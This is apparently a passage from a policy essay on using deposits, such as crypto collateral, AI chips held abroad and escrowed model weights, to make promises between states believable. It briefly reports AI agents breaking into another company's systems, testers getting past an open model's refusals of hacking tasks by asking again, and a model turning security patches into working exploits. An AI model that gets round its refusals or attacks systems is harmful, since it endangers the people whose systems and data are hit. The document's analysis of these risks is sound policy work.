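| Bidder pays | 5,650 dai | 0 |
| Bidder gets | 43.5 ETH | 50 ETH |
| Borrower gets back | 6.5 ETH, worth about $850 | 0 |
| Maker's loss | 0 | 5,650 dai, including its fee |

The bidder gained $6,500, mostly at Maker's expense. Maker was about 5 million dai short and covered the gap by creating and selling more of the tokens that carry votes on its rules. The token holders then extended the bidding time to six hours and later voted against compensating the borrowers.

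The code had followed its instructions exactly, but its designers had assumed that buyers would turn up whenever Maker needed to sell. In 1530, a blocked road would not have let anyone obtain the French princes without paying.

Mass liquidations have since become much larger. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, exchanges liquidated $19.3 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s $55K Crash Was Historic* (2026). On 20 and 21 November 2026, they liquidated another $2.7 billion as bitcoin fell to $55,000. Most of these positions were bets made with borrowed money on commercial exchanges rather than loans like Maker's, but the exchanges' computers close them in much the same way. Each forced sale can lower the price and trigger more sales.

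States would have to choose collateral that would hold its value if they broke their promise. Gold would be safer security for a government's promise not to start a war than the government's own bonds, whose price would collapse as soon as the war began.

| Question | Ethereum validator | Maker borrower in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the giver put at risk? | At least 32 ETH | Ether worth at least 1.5 times the loan |
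| Who holds it? | The network | A program on the ledger |
| Who decides that the pledge is forfeit? | The validators, by checking two signatures | The program, using prices from outside |
| What happens then? | The network destroys some or all of it | The program auctions it |
| When does the giver get it back? | After leaving, if nobody has proved an offence | On repaying the loan |

### Facts from outside the ledger

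A program on a blockchain can check signatures and balances by itself, but it cannot determine the dollar price of ether, let alone whether an army has left a mountain pass. Someone has to report such facts to it, and programmers call the reporter an oracle. The program will act on the report even if it is false.

In the crash of October 2025, a token called USDe, meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the Binance exchange while it traded close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's computers used Binance's own price and sold the collateral of customers who had pledged the token. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar errors, but a program cannot recover money it has already sent to strangers.

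Reports about politics are even easier to dispute. In March 2025 Polymarket, a betting site that uses a blockchain, had to settle bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Owners of a token called UMA voted on the answer. One owner with about a quarter of the votes backed "yes", and those who had bet on "yes" were paid, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. If a few million dollars of bets can attract this kind of manoeuvre, a treaty deposit of several billion would too.

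Under the Algiers Accords, a program could have replaced the Bank of England, which only had to follow instructions, but not Algeria, because somebody still had to count the 52 hostages getting off a plane. The program could get such facts from a government, a court, a vote or, as some people now suggest, an AI system, but the two sides would have to trust that source as much as they would trust a human judge.

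*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that AI agents post bonds of computing time or credits, which they lose if they break a contract. This scheme has the same limit, since it covers only tasks whose rules a machine can check.

The collateral's value may depend on a company outside the ledger. If a state deposited a billion digital dollars, the program would hold a billion tokens that a company had promised to exchange for real dollars. The largest issuers can freeze their tokens, and do so when American authorities ask. Depositing ether or bitcoin would avoid this risk, but the deposit might lose half its value before the treaty expired.

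### A deposit covers only its own value

In 2018 the economist Eric Budish asked how much money it takes to keep Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, safe. Bitcoin's operators, known as miners, post no deposits. They compete to add each block by doing vast numbers of calculations, and the winner gets a reward. Competition drives their spending up to roughly the value of the rewards, so an attacker trying to outpace them for an hour must spend about as much as they earn in an hour.

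Suppose an attack on Bitcoin takes six blocks, or about an hour, and would bring in $6 million. Bitcoin then has to pay miners more than $1 million per block to make the attack unprofitable. Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes, so protection against this single theft would cost more than $50 billion a year.

Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018), in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, replied that deposits provide much cheaper protection because an attacker would lose the deposit instead of an hour's running costs. Ethereum's present figures support this. Validators earn roughly 1.2 million ETH a year, about 2.6 per cent of the 43.8 million ETH they have deposited, while an attack that finalised two rival blocks would forfeit at least 14.6 million ETH.

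Budish accepts part of this. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), he, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden distinguish two ways an attack can hurt the attacker. The currency may collapse, which also harms honest owners, or the network may confiscate only the attacker's deposit. They prove that a network can achieve the second result if messages reach everyone within a known time and the attacker controls less than two-thirds of the deposits. But they don't count anything the attacker gains outside the ledger, for instance by betting beforehand that the currency will fall. A government trying to wreck a rival's financial system might not care about losing money at all.

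An attacker can also bribe validators instead of buying its own deposits. *STAKESURE* (2024) compares such bribes with and without slashing. Without slashing, a validator that takes a bribe loses nothing if the attack fails, so a small bribe may be enough. With slashing, the briber has to compensate validators for the possible loss of a third of all deposits. This is far more expensive, but somebody with enough to gain will still pay it. In mid-2023 validators' deposits were worth about $33 billion, while the assets recorded on Ethereum were worth about $410 billion, so the deposits alone could not guarantee everything on the ledger. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because no attacker could have stolen all of those assets at once.

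Code can make forfeiture after a breach nearly certain, but under the deterrence condition, even certain forfeiture is not enough if the pledge is worth less than the gain from breaking the promise.

Code also cannot confiscate collateral that nobody has deposited. When Iran's Security Account fell below $500 million in 1992, a program could have detected the shortfall within seconds, but it could not have made Iran deposit more.

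### When people overrule the code

In the spring of 2016, thousands of investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June, somebody found a flaw that let them withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of what it was supposed to do. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the thief, argued that the money was therefore legally his.

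The program's rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most users installed the new version in July. A minority objected that a ledger people could rewrite was worth no more than a bank's. They kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the ether.

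Such rescues are rare. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that held more than 500,000 ETH for customers of the software company Parity. The owners asked for a rescue and did not get one. The DAO had far more investors, including many whose opinions mattered to the developers, so influence may have counted as much as justice in deciding who was rescued.

Users' power to overrule the code also helps to enforce its rules. If attackers gained control of the ledger and kept proof of their offences out of it, the honest users could agree on a new version that removed the attackers' deposits. A validator's promise therefore ultimately depends on what a large, loosely organised group would do in an emergency. They would probably act against a blatant attack, because their own savings would be at stake.

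Lending programs give some people this power in ordinary times as well. According to Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*, Aave, a successor to Maker in lending, liquidates loans when the collateral falls below a threshold, but owners of its token can vote to change its settings, and a small group of guardians can pause its markets in an emergency. Thompson (2026), in *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return*, describes a proposal that September to reset the thresholds for ether and bitcoin after a year of violent price swings. The proposal may well be prudent, but a state that left a deposit under such rules would want to know who owned the voting tokens.

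Two rival states could write a program that nobody could amend, and accept that a flaw like The DAO's might cost one of them its deposit. They would still depend on the people who run the ledger, and governments can coerce those people. In August 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where ether comes from. By November most new Ethereum blocks were coming through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Other validators still included them, so the sanctions delayed those payments but did not stop them. Russia or China would still notice that the United States had influenced a ledger that was supposed to be outside any government's control.

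## AI chips housed in another country

A state that deposits gold or ether cannot use it until the holder gives it back, but it can keep using AI chips housed in another country. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by housing a large number of its chips in a country over which it has little control and running its AI systems on them remotely. If it then used AI to attack a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

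Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy research groups, call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today. They would start with less demanding measures, such as giving Congress a firmer say over first strikes. They propose escrow for a future in which those measures fall short and a war over AI looks much more likely than it does now.

### Why a rival might strike first

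Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. If one succeeds well before anyone abroad, the United States might use the system to design new weapons, cripple other countries' computers or manipulate their politics. Some writers think this could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Other governments would then survive only as long as Washington let them. Patell and Guest call an American decision to destroy such a rival "trampling".

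Such an advantage may never be possible, because the United States would have to be able to prevent or survive nuclear retaliation. But a rival may fear it anyway and act while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect frightened states to begin with spying and sabotage, such as tampering with an AI system during its training, and to move on to wider hostilities if the danger looks grave enough. Patell and Guest worry most about a preventive war, which a government might start even at the risk of a nuclear exchange if it thought it would otherwise be destroyed.

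The United States could promise not to dominate other states, but this is the same problem as in the mountain pass case, with much higher stakes, and the usual ways of making a promise believable work badly here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, and other states could hardly threaten to stop dealing with a country that no longer needed them. Spending a lot of money now as a sign of good faith wouldn't help either. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would spend the money even more readily than a peaceful one, because it would need them not to act until it was ready.

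A deposit does not have this fault, because an aggressive government would lose it by attacking.

### How large a deposit, and for which government

In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state first chooses the size of its deposit, m. The rival sees the deposit and either goes to war, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V by dominating the rival, and the rival loses V_B. A restrained leader gains nothing from domination.

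In this example with invented figures, c is 1, V is 6 and V_B is 10.

| What happens | Result for an aggressive leader | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival goes to war | −1 − m | −1 |
| The rival waits and the leader dominates it | 6 − m | −10 |
| The rival waits and the leader leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |

Without a deposit, an aggressive leader would dominate the rival and gain 6. A rival that expects this goes to war, since it would rather lose 1 than 10. If the deposit is at least 6, the leader gains nothing by attacking, and the rival can safely wait:

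m ≥ V

This is the same as the deterrence condition for a perfect trigger, written with different symbols. Restrained and aggressive governments both make the deposit because both want to avoid the war, so the deposit binds an aggressive government without revealing that it is aggressive. The deposit could reveal this only if the aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects a rival it spares to catch up and become dangerous. Even then, the deposit would have to be at least 7 to cover the gain from domination and the cost of the war.

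In the table, the leader loses its deposit if the rival attacks first, even though the leader has broken no promise. A real agreement should return the chips in that case, since few governments would accept a penalty for being attacked.

Governments also change. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained leader may turn aggressive, with probability p, before it obtains its advantage. (In the deterrence condition, p was the chance of forfeiture after a breach.) If the rival waits, it then loses pV_B on average, and if it fights it loses c. It waits only if

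p ≤ c/V_B

If c is 1 and V_B is 10, the limit is 10 per cent. A rival that puts the chance of an aggressive government at 5 per cent expects to lose 0.5 by waiting, so it waits; at 20 per cent it expects to lose 2, so it goes to war. If the Chinese government looked ahead over two or three American presidential elections, it might easily put the chance above 10 per cent.

Patell and Guest present this as a second difficulty, but it arises only if the deposit is too small to deter the new government. If m exceeds what even the most aggressive president could hope to gain, the rival need not care who wins the election. So p is best understood as the chance that a government the deposit cannot deter will come to power.

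On this reading, the deposit can be smaller than the model's first condition suggests. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a future American government would gain nothing from domination, a 15 per cent chance that it would gain 6, and a 5 per cent chance that it would gain 20. With no deposit, p is 20 per cent and the rival goes to war. A deposit of 6 would restrain every government except one that would gain 20. That lowers p to 5 per cent, so the rival waits instead of going to war.

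The rival can also tolerate a higher p if it doubts that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. If it puts the chance of this ever happening at 30 per cent, it can tolerate a p of up to about 33 per cent instead of 10. It can also tolerate a higher p if the war would be terrible. With c at 5 instead of 1, and the advantage certain, it would wait for any p up to 50 per cent. Patell and Guest think real governments will have many such doubts, so modest reassurance might be enough.

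### When the chips come back

If the United States recovered its deposit on a fixed date, it could wait for that date, as Germany could while the Allies occupied the Rhineland. Chips, however, could stay abroad indefinitely because their owner could still use them, which is the most attractive part of the proposal.

The drawback of remote use is that the United States could use the deposited chips to design weapons for an attack until the day it attacked. Once the designs were finished, losing the chips would matter much less to it. The host could prevent this only by monitoring what the chips were doing, and no government would willingly allow that for military work. The chips are better security if the attack depends on AI systems that must keep running while it lasts. Destroying the chips would then weaken the attack, which seizing a deposit of money could not do, as well as make it more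 expensive.

Patell and Guest also propose a rule under which the United States would recover its deposit a set number of years after its AI reached an agreed level. During those years the rival could negotiate or catch up. This would suit a rival that expects any American lead to be temporary. But the two governments would have to agree on when the AI had reached that level, and the United States would have a reason to announce it early so that the waiting period would start sooner.

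Whatever the rule for returning the chips, somebody has to decide whether the United States has broken its promise. An invasion would be obvious, but an attack with AI might be hard to recognize as an attack. Patell and Guest mention a 2014 bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts. The bill defined these as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by machines might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. If the attack were covert sabotage, the host might spend months working out who was responsible.

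### A shrinking deposit and a growing temptation

A deposit large enough to restrain a would-be conqueror may be larger than any Congress would approve. Economic growth makes this worse by shrinking the deposit relative to the economy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 per cent of the country's output. If the United States sent abroad everything this money bought, and AI later made the American economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth about 0.2 per cent of a year's output, even if the chips had kept their full value.

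The chips would lose value because newer chips do the same work for less money. In the next example, also invented, chips lose a third of their value every year while the gain from breaking the promise doubles. The last column gives the value of the new chips that the United States would have to add each year to keep the deposit as large as the gain.

| Year | Value of the original chips | Gain from a breach | New chips needed that year |
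|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 53 |
| 4 | 18 | 160 | 107 |

At the start, the deposit is worth nine times the gain. This ratio falls by two-thirds every year, so the deposit is only just large enough after two years. Tripling the original deposit would keep it large enough for only one more year.

Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy. In the example, the United States would have to send new chips worth twice as much in year 4 as in year 3, and double the value again in year 5. An American government could refuse to send a shipment, which would leave the rival in much the same position as the United States when Iran stopped refilling the Security Account. The missed shipment would at least give the rival some warning.

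Losing the chips would hurt the United States more if it had little computing power left elsewhere, so their price may be the wrong measure of the deposit. An agreement could instead require the United States to keep a fixed share of its computing power abroad, say half. The deposit would then grow with the American AI industry, and the two countries would not have to negotiate a new figure every year. To check the share, however, the rival would need to know how many chips the United States had at home, including any in secret data centres.

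Another suggestion is to deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An original copy of the Declaration of Independence would be as rare in a much wealthier world as it is now, and the holder would have little use for it. But the threat of losing it seems unlikely to deter a president who was prepared to subjugate China.

### Taking the chips back by force

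A country strong enough to overpower a nuclear power could presumably also send soldiers to a data centre in a neutral state. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack on the rival. The United States would have to strike both places at once, which is harder than striking one.

This reply is stronger than it looks, because the United States can disarm its rival just by destroying things, but to recover its deposit it has to capture delicate machines intact before anyone in the building can wreck them.

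A greater difficulty is that the host might not want to destroy the chips. By then the United States would have shown that it could defeat anyone, and destroying the chips would not save the victim and might well make the host the next target. King Stephen could not bring himself to punish even a minor baron who had cheated him, and the host would have to punish the most powerful state in history. The United States could also offer the host a share of the gains for doing nothing, just as Schelling's house seller could buy off the third party to the bet. Patell and Guest consider taking the decision away from people by using machinery that would automatically lock or degrade American assets after a first strike.

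Suppose the chips are worth 100 to the United States, and it believes they are safe as long as it keeps its promise. If it thinks the host has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them in time, they will deter any attack that would gain it less than 90. If it thinks the chance is 20 per cent, they will deter only attacks that would gain it less than 20. As American power grows, this chance will probably fall, while the chips lose value and the gain from an attack rises. Escrow is therefore most reliable in the early years, when the United States is only slightly ahead and has least to gain by attacking. It could still be useful then, because a rival considering war would make its decision before the American lead became overwhelming.

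### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar arrangement for a different purpose, which is to let states check that each other's AI systems obey a treaty without learning each other's secrets. A neutral state or an international institution would control a data centre, and both sides would guard and inspect it. In normal times, nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed.

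The first such building could be small and only run checks. Later, states could move large numbers of chips into neutral data centres and use them there to train and run AI. A state that abandoned the treaty would then lose access to some of its own computing power. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties increase their shares gradually and together.

| Question | Patell and Guest's escrow | Neutral data centre |
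|---|---|---|
| What does the giver put at risk? | American chips | Chips belonging to each party |
| Who holds it? | A country over which the United States has little control | A neutral state or institution, with both sides guarding the building |
| Who decides that the giver broke its promise? | The host, in effect | Each party, since either could act alone |
| What happens then? | The host seizes or destroys the chips | The chips stay behind, or one side wipes or destroys them |
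| When does the giver get it back? | Never, or some years after AI reaches an agreed level | No agreed date |

The neutral data centre has two advantages as security. Both sides put up pledges, as Raub recommends when both can cheat, and each can begin with a small one. It also depends less on the host having the courage to punish a side that cheats. Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the equipment by itself, mainly to protect its secrets if somebody attacked the building. A state that the United States had betrayed could use the same right to retaliate, and would have a stronger motive than the host to do so.

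But that state could also destroy the American chips even if the United States had done nothing wrong. Having its own chips in the same building would give it a reason not to, but only a weak one if American chips outnumbered its own ten to one.

Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral data centre would give its host little power. This is plausible for a small data centre that only checks AI systems, but a country that housed a large share of a superpower's chips could demand major concessions by threatening to cut off their electricity. They suggest using several host countries so that no single host could make this threat. They also accept that a host can always seize a data centre by force, whatever the building's status under the treaty, and that nobody has published a reliable way to secure one against the most capable spies.

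### Chips in the Gulf

No state has pledged its chips yet, but American companies are already placing some abroad for commercial reasons. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt.

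According to Converge Digest, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will run it. G42 will probably own the chips in it. But American companies may own most of the chips on the campus as a whole, since Just Security cites reports that G42 would get only a fifth of the 500,000 chips the UAE could import each year.

*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page by the research group Epoch AI last updated on 18 November 2026, shows no chips running at the site yet. Epoch expects the first 200 megawatts to start in December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $7.6 billion. It expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, equal to about 2 million H100s and costing $37.9 billion. These estimates are rough because Epoch's latest satellite picture of the site is a year old.

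Stargate UAE would be a small pledge for the United States. Even the finished project would cost less than 6 per cent of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, so the United States would still have many clusters if it lost the one in Abu Dhabi.

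The chips would matter far more to the UAE. When the export deals were new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to build the most advanced data centres. Stargate UAE would have five times that many when finished. Williamson warns against giving a pledge to a holder that wants it more than the giver does.

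The UAE could take the chips. Its forces could occupy the building, or it could cut the power, which state-backed companies supply. OpenAI and Oracle could shut out customers who used the chips through them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that cloud companies can already do this, but that this method does not work on chips that someone else holds. Chips that stop working when their maker withholds a licence are still largely theoretical. So the UAE could probably keep using seized chips, at least until they needed spare parts.

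The UAE has strong reasons not to seize the chips. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to advanced American technology. If it seized the chips, it could not expect to get more. Two of Reuters' sources also place Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

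These facts reassure American companies, but they make the UAE a poor choice to hold chips as security for a promise to China. The Chinese government would not believe that the UAE would destroy American chips on its behalf with American soldiers nearby. The site might also hinder inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres out of military installations, because inspectors there might learn secrets unrelated to AI. A data centre outside the base would avoid most of this risk, but its neighbours might still object to Chinese inspectors.

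Data centres abroad can be attacked in a war, a danger that Patell and Guest do not discuss. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the strikes interrupted banking and payments. Amazon's services in the region had still not fully recovered in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Mohsen Rezaei, the security chief who refused to give up Iran's uranium, warned in October that Iran could attack data centres across the region if the war resumed.

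A country outside the agreement can destroy the pledged chips even if nobody has broken a promise. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of losing its chips after a breach and a 30 per cent chance of losing them to that country's missiles even if it kept its promise, chips worth 100 would deter only breaches that gained it less than 50.

The UAE is now considering dividing the rest of the campus among several sites, with air defences and some of the buildings underground or inside mountains. This protection would make the chips less useful as a pledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. If the host were afraid to act, a state that the United States had attacked might still be able to destroy chips above ground itself, without firing at American soil. It could not easily destroy chips inside a mountain,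 so it would depend entirely on the host.

Spreading the chips over several countries might work better. The United States would have to recapture all the sites at once, no single host could steal everything, and a war in one country would not destroy the whole deposit. But large training runs work best when the chips are close together, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes, and every extra site needs its own power connection and cooling. Spreading the chips out for safety would therefore make them less useful to the United States, which might then prefer to keep them at home.

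## Model weights as a pledge

A state could keep its chips at home and deposit a trained AI model instead. The model's weights are a file of numbers, which a courier could carry abroad on a single drive. But unlike a king who sent his son abroad as a hostage, the state would still have the original, so depositing a copy would not by itself deprive it of anything.

No government or AI company seems to have proposed holding model weights in escrow as security for a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states could respond to forbidden projects with sanctions, asset restrictions and, if those failed, narrow cyber or military operations, all of which are direct coercion. Because there is no experience or detailed plan to examine, any judgement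 of weights escrow has to rest on the properties of weights.

Pledging model weights could mean three things. In a disclosure deposit, the owner keeps using its model, and a holder has a copy that it will publish or give to the rival if the owner breaks its promise. In a sole-copy deposit, the owner has no usable copy, and the model runs only where the holder can switch it off. An inspection copy lets the rival test the model.

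| Question | Disclosure deposit | Sole-copy deposit | Inspection copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the giver put at risk? | The secrecy of its model | The use of its model | Nothing |
| Who holds it? | A neutral state, or several custodians | Whoever controls the building where the model runs | Inspectors |
| Who decides that the giver broke its promise? | The holder or custodians | The holder | Whoever the treaty names, using the inspectors' findings |
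| What happens then? | The rival or the public gets the model | The holder switches the model off or deletes it | The inspectors report the breach |
| When does the giver get it back? | Never, because nobody can return a secret | When the treaty ends | After the tests, though it makes no difference |

### The threat to disclose

Businesses already deposit secrets of this kind. A company that buys software usually gets a version that computers can run but programmers cannot easily change, so it would struggle to maintain the software without the supplier. To protect the customer, the supplier deposits the readable source code with an escrow agent, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Careful agents test the deposit by building a working program from it, and a good contract requires the supplier to deposit each new version. States that pledge model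 weights could likewise have the deposit tested and add each new version to it.

Software escrow, though, is meant to compensate the customer, who gets a limited licence that courts can enforce. By the time the agent releases the code, the supplier has usually closed or lost interest, so the secret is worth little to it. Under a treaty, disclosing the weights would have to hurt a state that was still powerful, and no court could control what the recipient did with the model.

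The holder would first have to check that it had the right file. The owner might deposit last year's model, or one trained to sabotage the work of whoever ran it. Inspectors could check that the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, matches that of the model in daily use. This would not reveal whether the owner had a better model in a secret laboratory. The pledge depends on the owner wanting to keep the weights secret from its rival, so spare copies in the owner's hands do not weaken it, but it loses its force if a spy has already given the rival the weights.

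The holder could also cheat without leaving a trace, by running the model itself or selling a copy to the rival, and still return the original file intact. The model would be very valuable to the holder, and the holder would lose nothing by keeping a copy if nobody found out, so the holder's condition is not met.

Encryption can fix much of this. The owner encrypts the file and divides the key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The owner represents the key as a number, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each custodian a different point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to redraw the line and recover the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. If the owner uses a suitable curve instead of a line, recovering the key takes three points.

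Suppose five states hold one point each and any three can rebuild the key. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is below 1 per cent. If each has a 70 per cent chance of acting after a real breach, the chance that at least three will act is about 84 per cent. By the deterrence condition, a secret worth 100 to its owner would then deter the owner from breaches worth up to about 83, compared with 60 if one such state held the whole key. But these figures assume that the custodians decide independently. Five governments afraid of the same superpower might all hold back, and then dividing the key would protect the secret without making the threat more believable.

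### A secret that expires

The value of a deposited model falls quickly. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had led it, each for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Some of them took the lead by margins too small to be statistically significant, so the meaningful leads were a little longer.

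These figures overstate how steep the decline would be for a treaty between the United States and China, because the companies overtaking one another were all American. The better measure is how far the rival trails, and according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If China obtained the American weights, it would gain only the time it still needed to catch up by itself.

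| Months since the deposit | Months gained if the rival was 4 behind | If it was 7 behind | If it was 14 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit the value of model weights as a pledge. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed models, or six months by a stricter test. The gap was 8 points on the index, which would be about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leaders.

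The true gap may be larger, because AI companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions the models' developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by a factor of almost two. Even eight months would be a short time for a treaty deposit to keep its value, given that Germany held French territory for more than two years.

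To keep the pledge valuable, the owner would have to deposit every new leading model, or about seven a year at the recent pace. The owner could refuse at any time, as with shipments of new chips.

Even with regular updates, the United States would risk only about seven months of its lead. Losing that would be a serious commercial loss, but it probably would not stop a government that was ready to start a war. The loss would matter far more if the model could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The pledge would then be better than gold in one respect, because the more power the model gave its owner, the more the owner would lose by sharing it.

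Disclosing the weights works only if the victim can use them in time. It would have to load them onto its own chips and run them while under attack, and with a tenth as many chips as the attacker, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Disclosure would therefore work better against a slow breach, such as a forbidden military programme that took a year, than against an attack that was over in an afternoon.

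### Publishing a dangerous model

Publication would punish the owner, but it would also give the model to criminals and terrorists everywhere. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why nobody could undo publication. People can copy published weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where its maker cannot monitor them. The safeguards on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model the institute tested, were already weak. It sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times.

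A recent experiment gives some idea of the damage. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 an open model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's measure of hacking ability.

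Much of the harm from publishing a leading model would therefore come from making its abilities widely available sooner. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and describes this lag as time in which defenders can prepare. Publication would take that time away. The holder could delay publication to protect hospitals and banks, but the owner's secret would lose value during the delay, so publication would then hurt the owner less too. AISI does not assume that open models will match the latest jumps in closed models' hacking ability, so the harm could last longer than the past gap suggests.

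Some people think open models do more to protect the public than this implies. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can later stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger when a holder publishes a powerful model suddenly, because the defenders would have had no time to use it first.

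A holder would hesitate to publish the weights if doing so put its own hospitals at risk, much as King Stephen hesitated to kill his hostage, and the owner would know this. The owner would greatly mind publication only if the model were powerful, and publishing a powerful model may be reckless. Automatic release would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm would then make the model permanently available to everyone.

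Giving the weights only to the injured state would be safer, because fewer criminals would get the model. That state would also get some compensation, and in the experiments Raub reviewed, compensation made people more willing to trust. But the prospect of receiving the weights would give the rival a reason to invent a breach or bribe the custodians. The owner would also have to agree in advance that its main adversary might receive its best AI system. An American president could probably sign such a treaty only if the alternative looked like war.

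### The only copy

A sole-copy deposit avoids disclosure altogether. If the owner breaks its promise, the holder stops the model and the owner can no longer use it. This works only if the holder knows that the owner has no other copy.

It is very hard to know that a laboratory has not kept a copy of the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail. A laboratory can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but no similar test proves that it does not have one. Turner's inspectors would have faced the same difficulty with undeclared warheads, although warheads are heavy and have to be guarded.

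*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on chips or on devices attached to them, and are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. They would not detect a copy of the weights kept on a memory card in a drawer, because storing it uses no chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These might uncover a hidden copy, but the paper notes that the first two depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal or convincing they are. That could limit their use here, since hiding a memory card might take only one person.

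The parties would do better to keep every copy inside the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests securing the weights there and then monitoring the site closely. The owner would have to train the model there from the start, while the other side watched. A slow connection to the outside would help. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes almost twelve days to leak out. At ten kilobytes a second it takes more than three years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. But ten kilobytes a second carries only enough text for perhaps fifty conversations at once, so the owner could not use the model to run a large business or an army.

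Dividing the decryption key among custodians would not solve the problem. The owner could keep an encrypted file at home and need the custodians' help to start the model. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machine might then save a copy. Some chips have protected areas meant to prevent this, but *Mechanisms* warns that existing ones may not withstand a well-equipped state. The holder could also steal the weights this way if the model ran in its own building.

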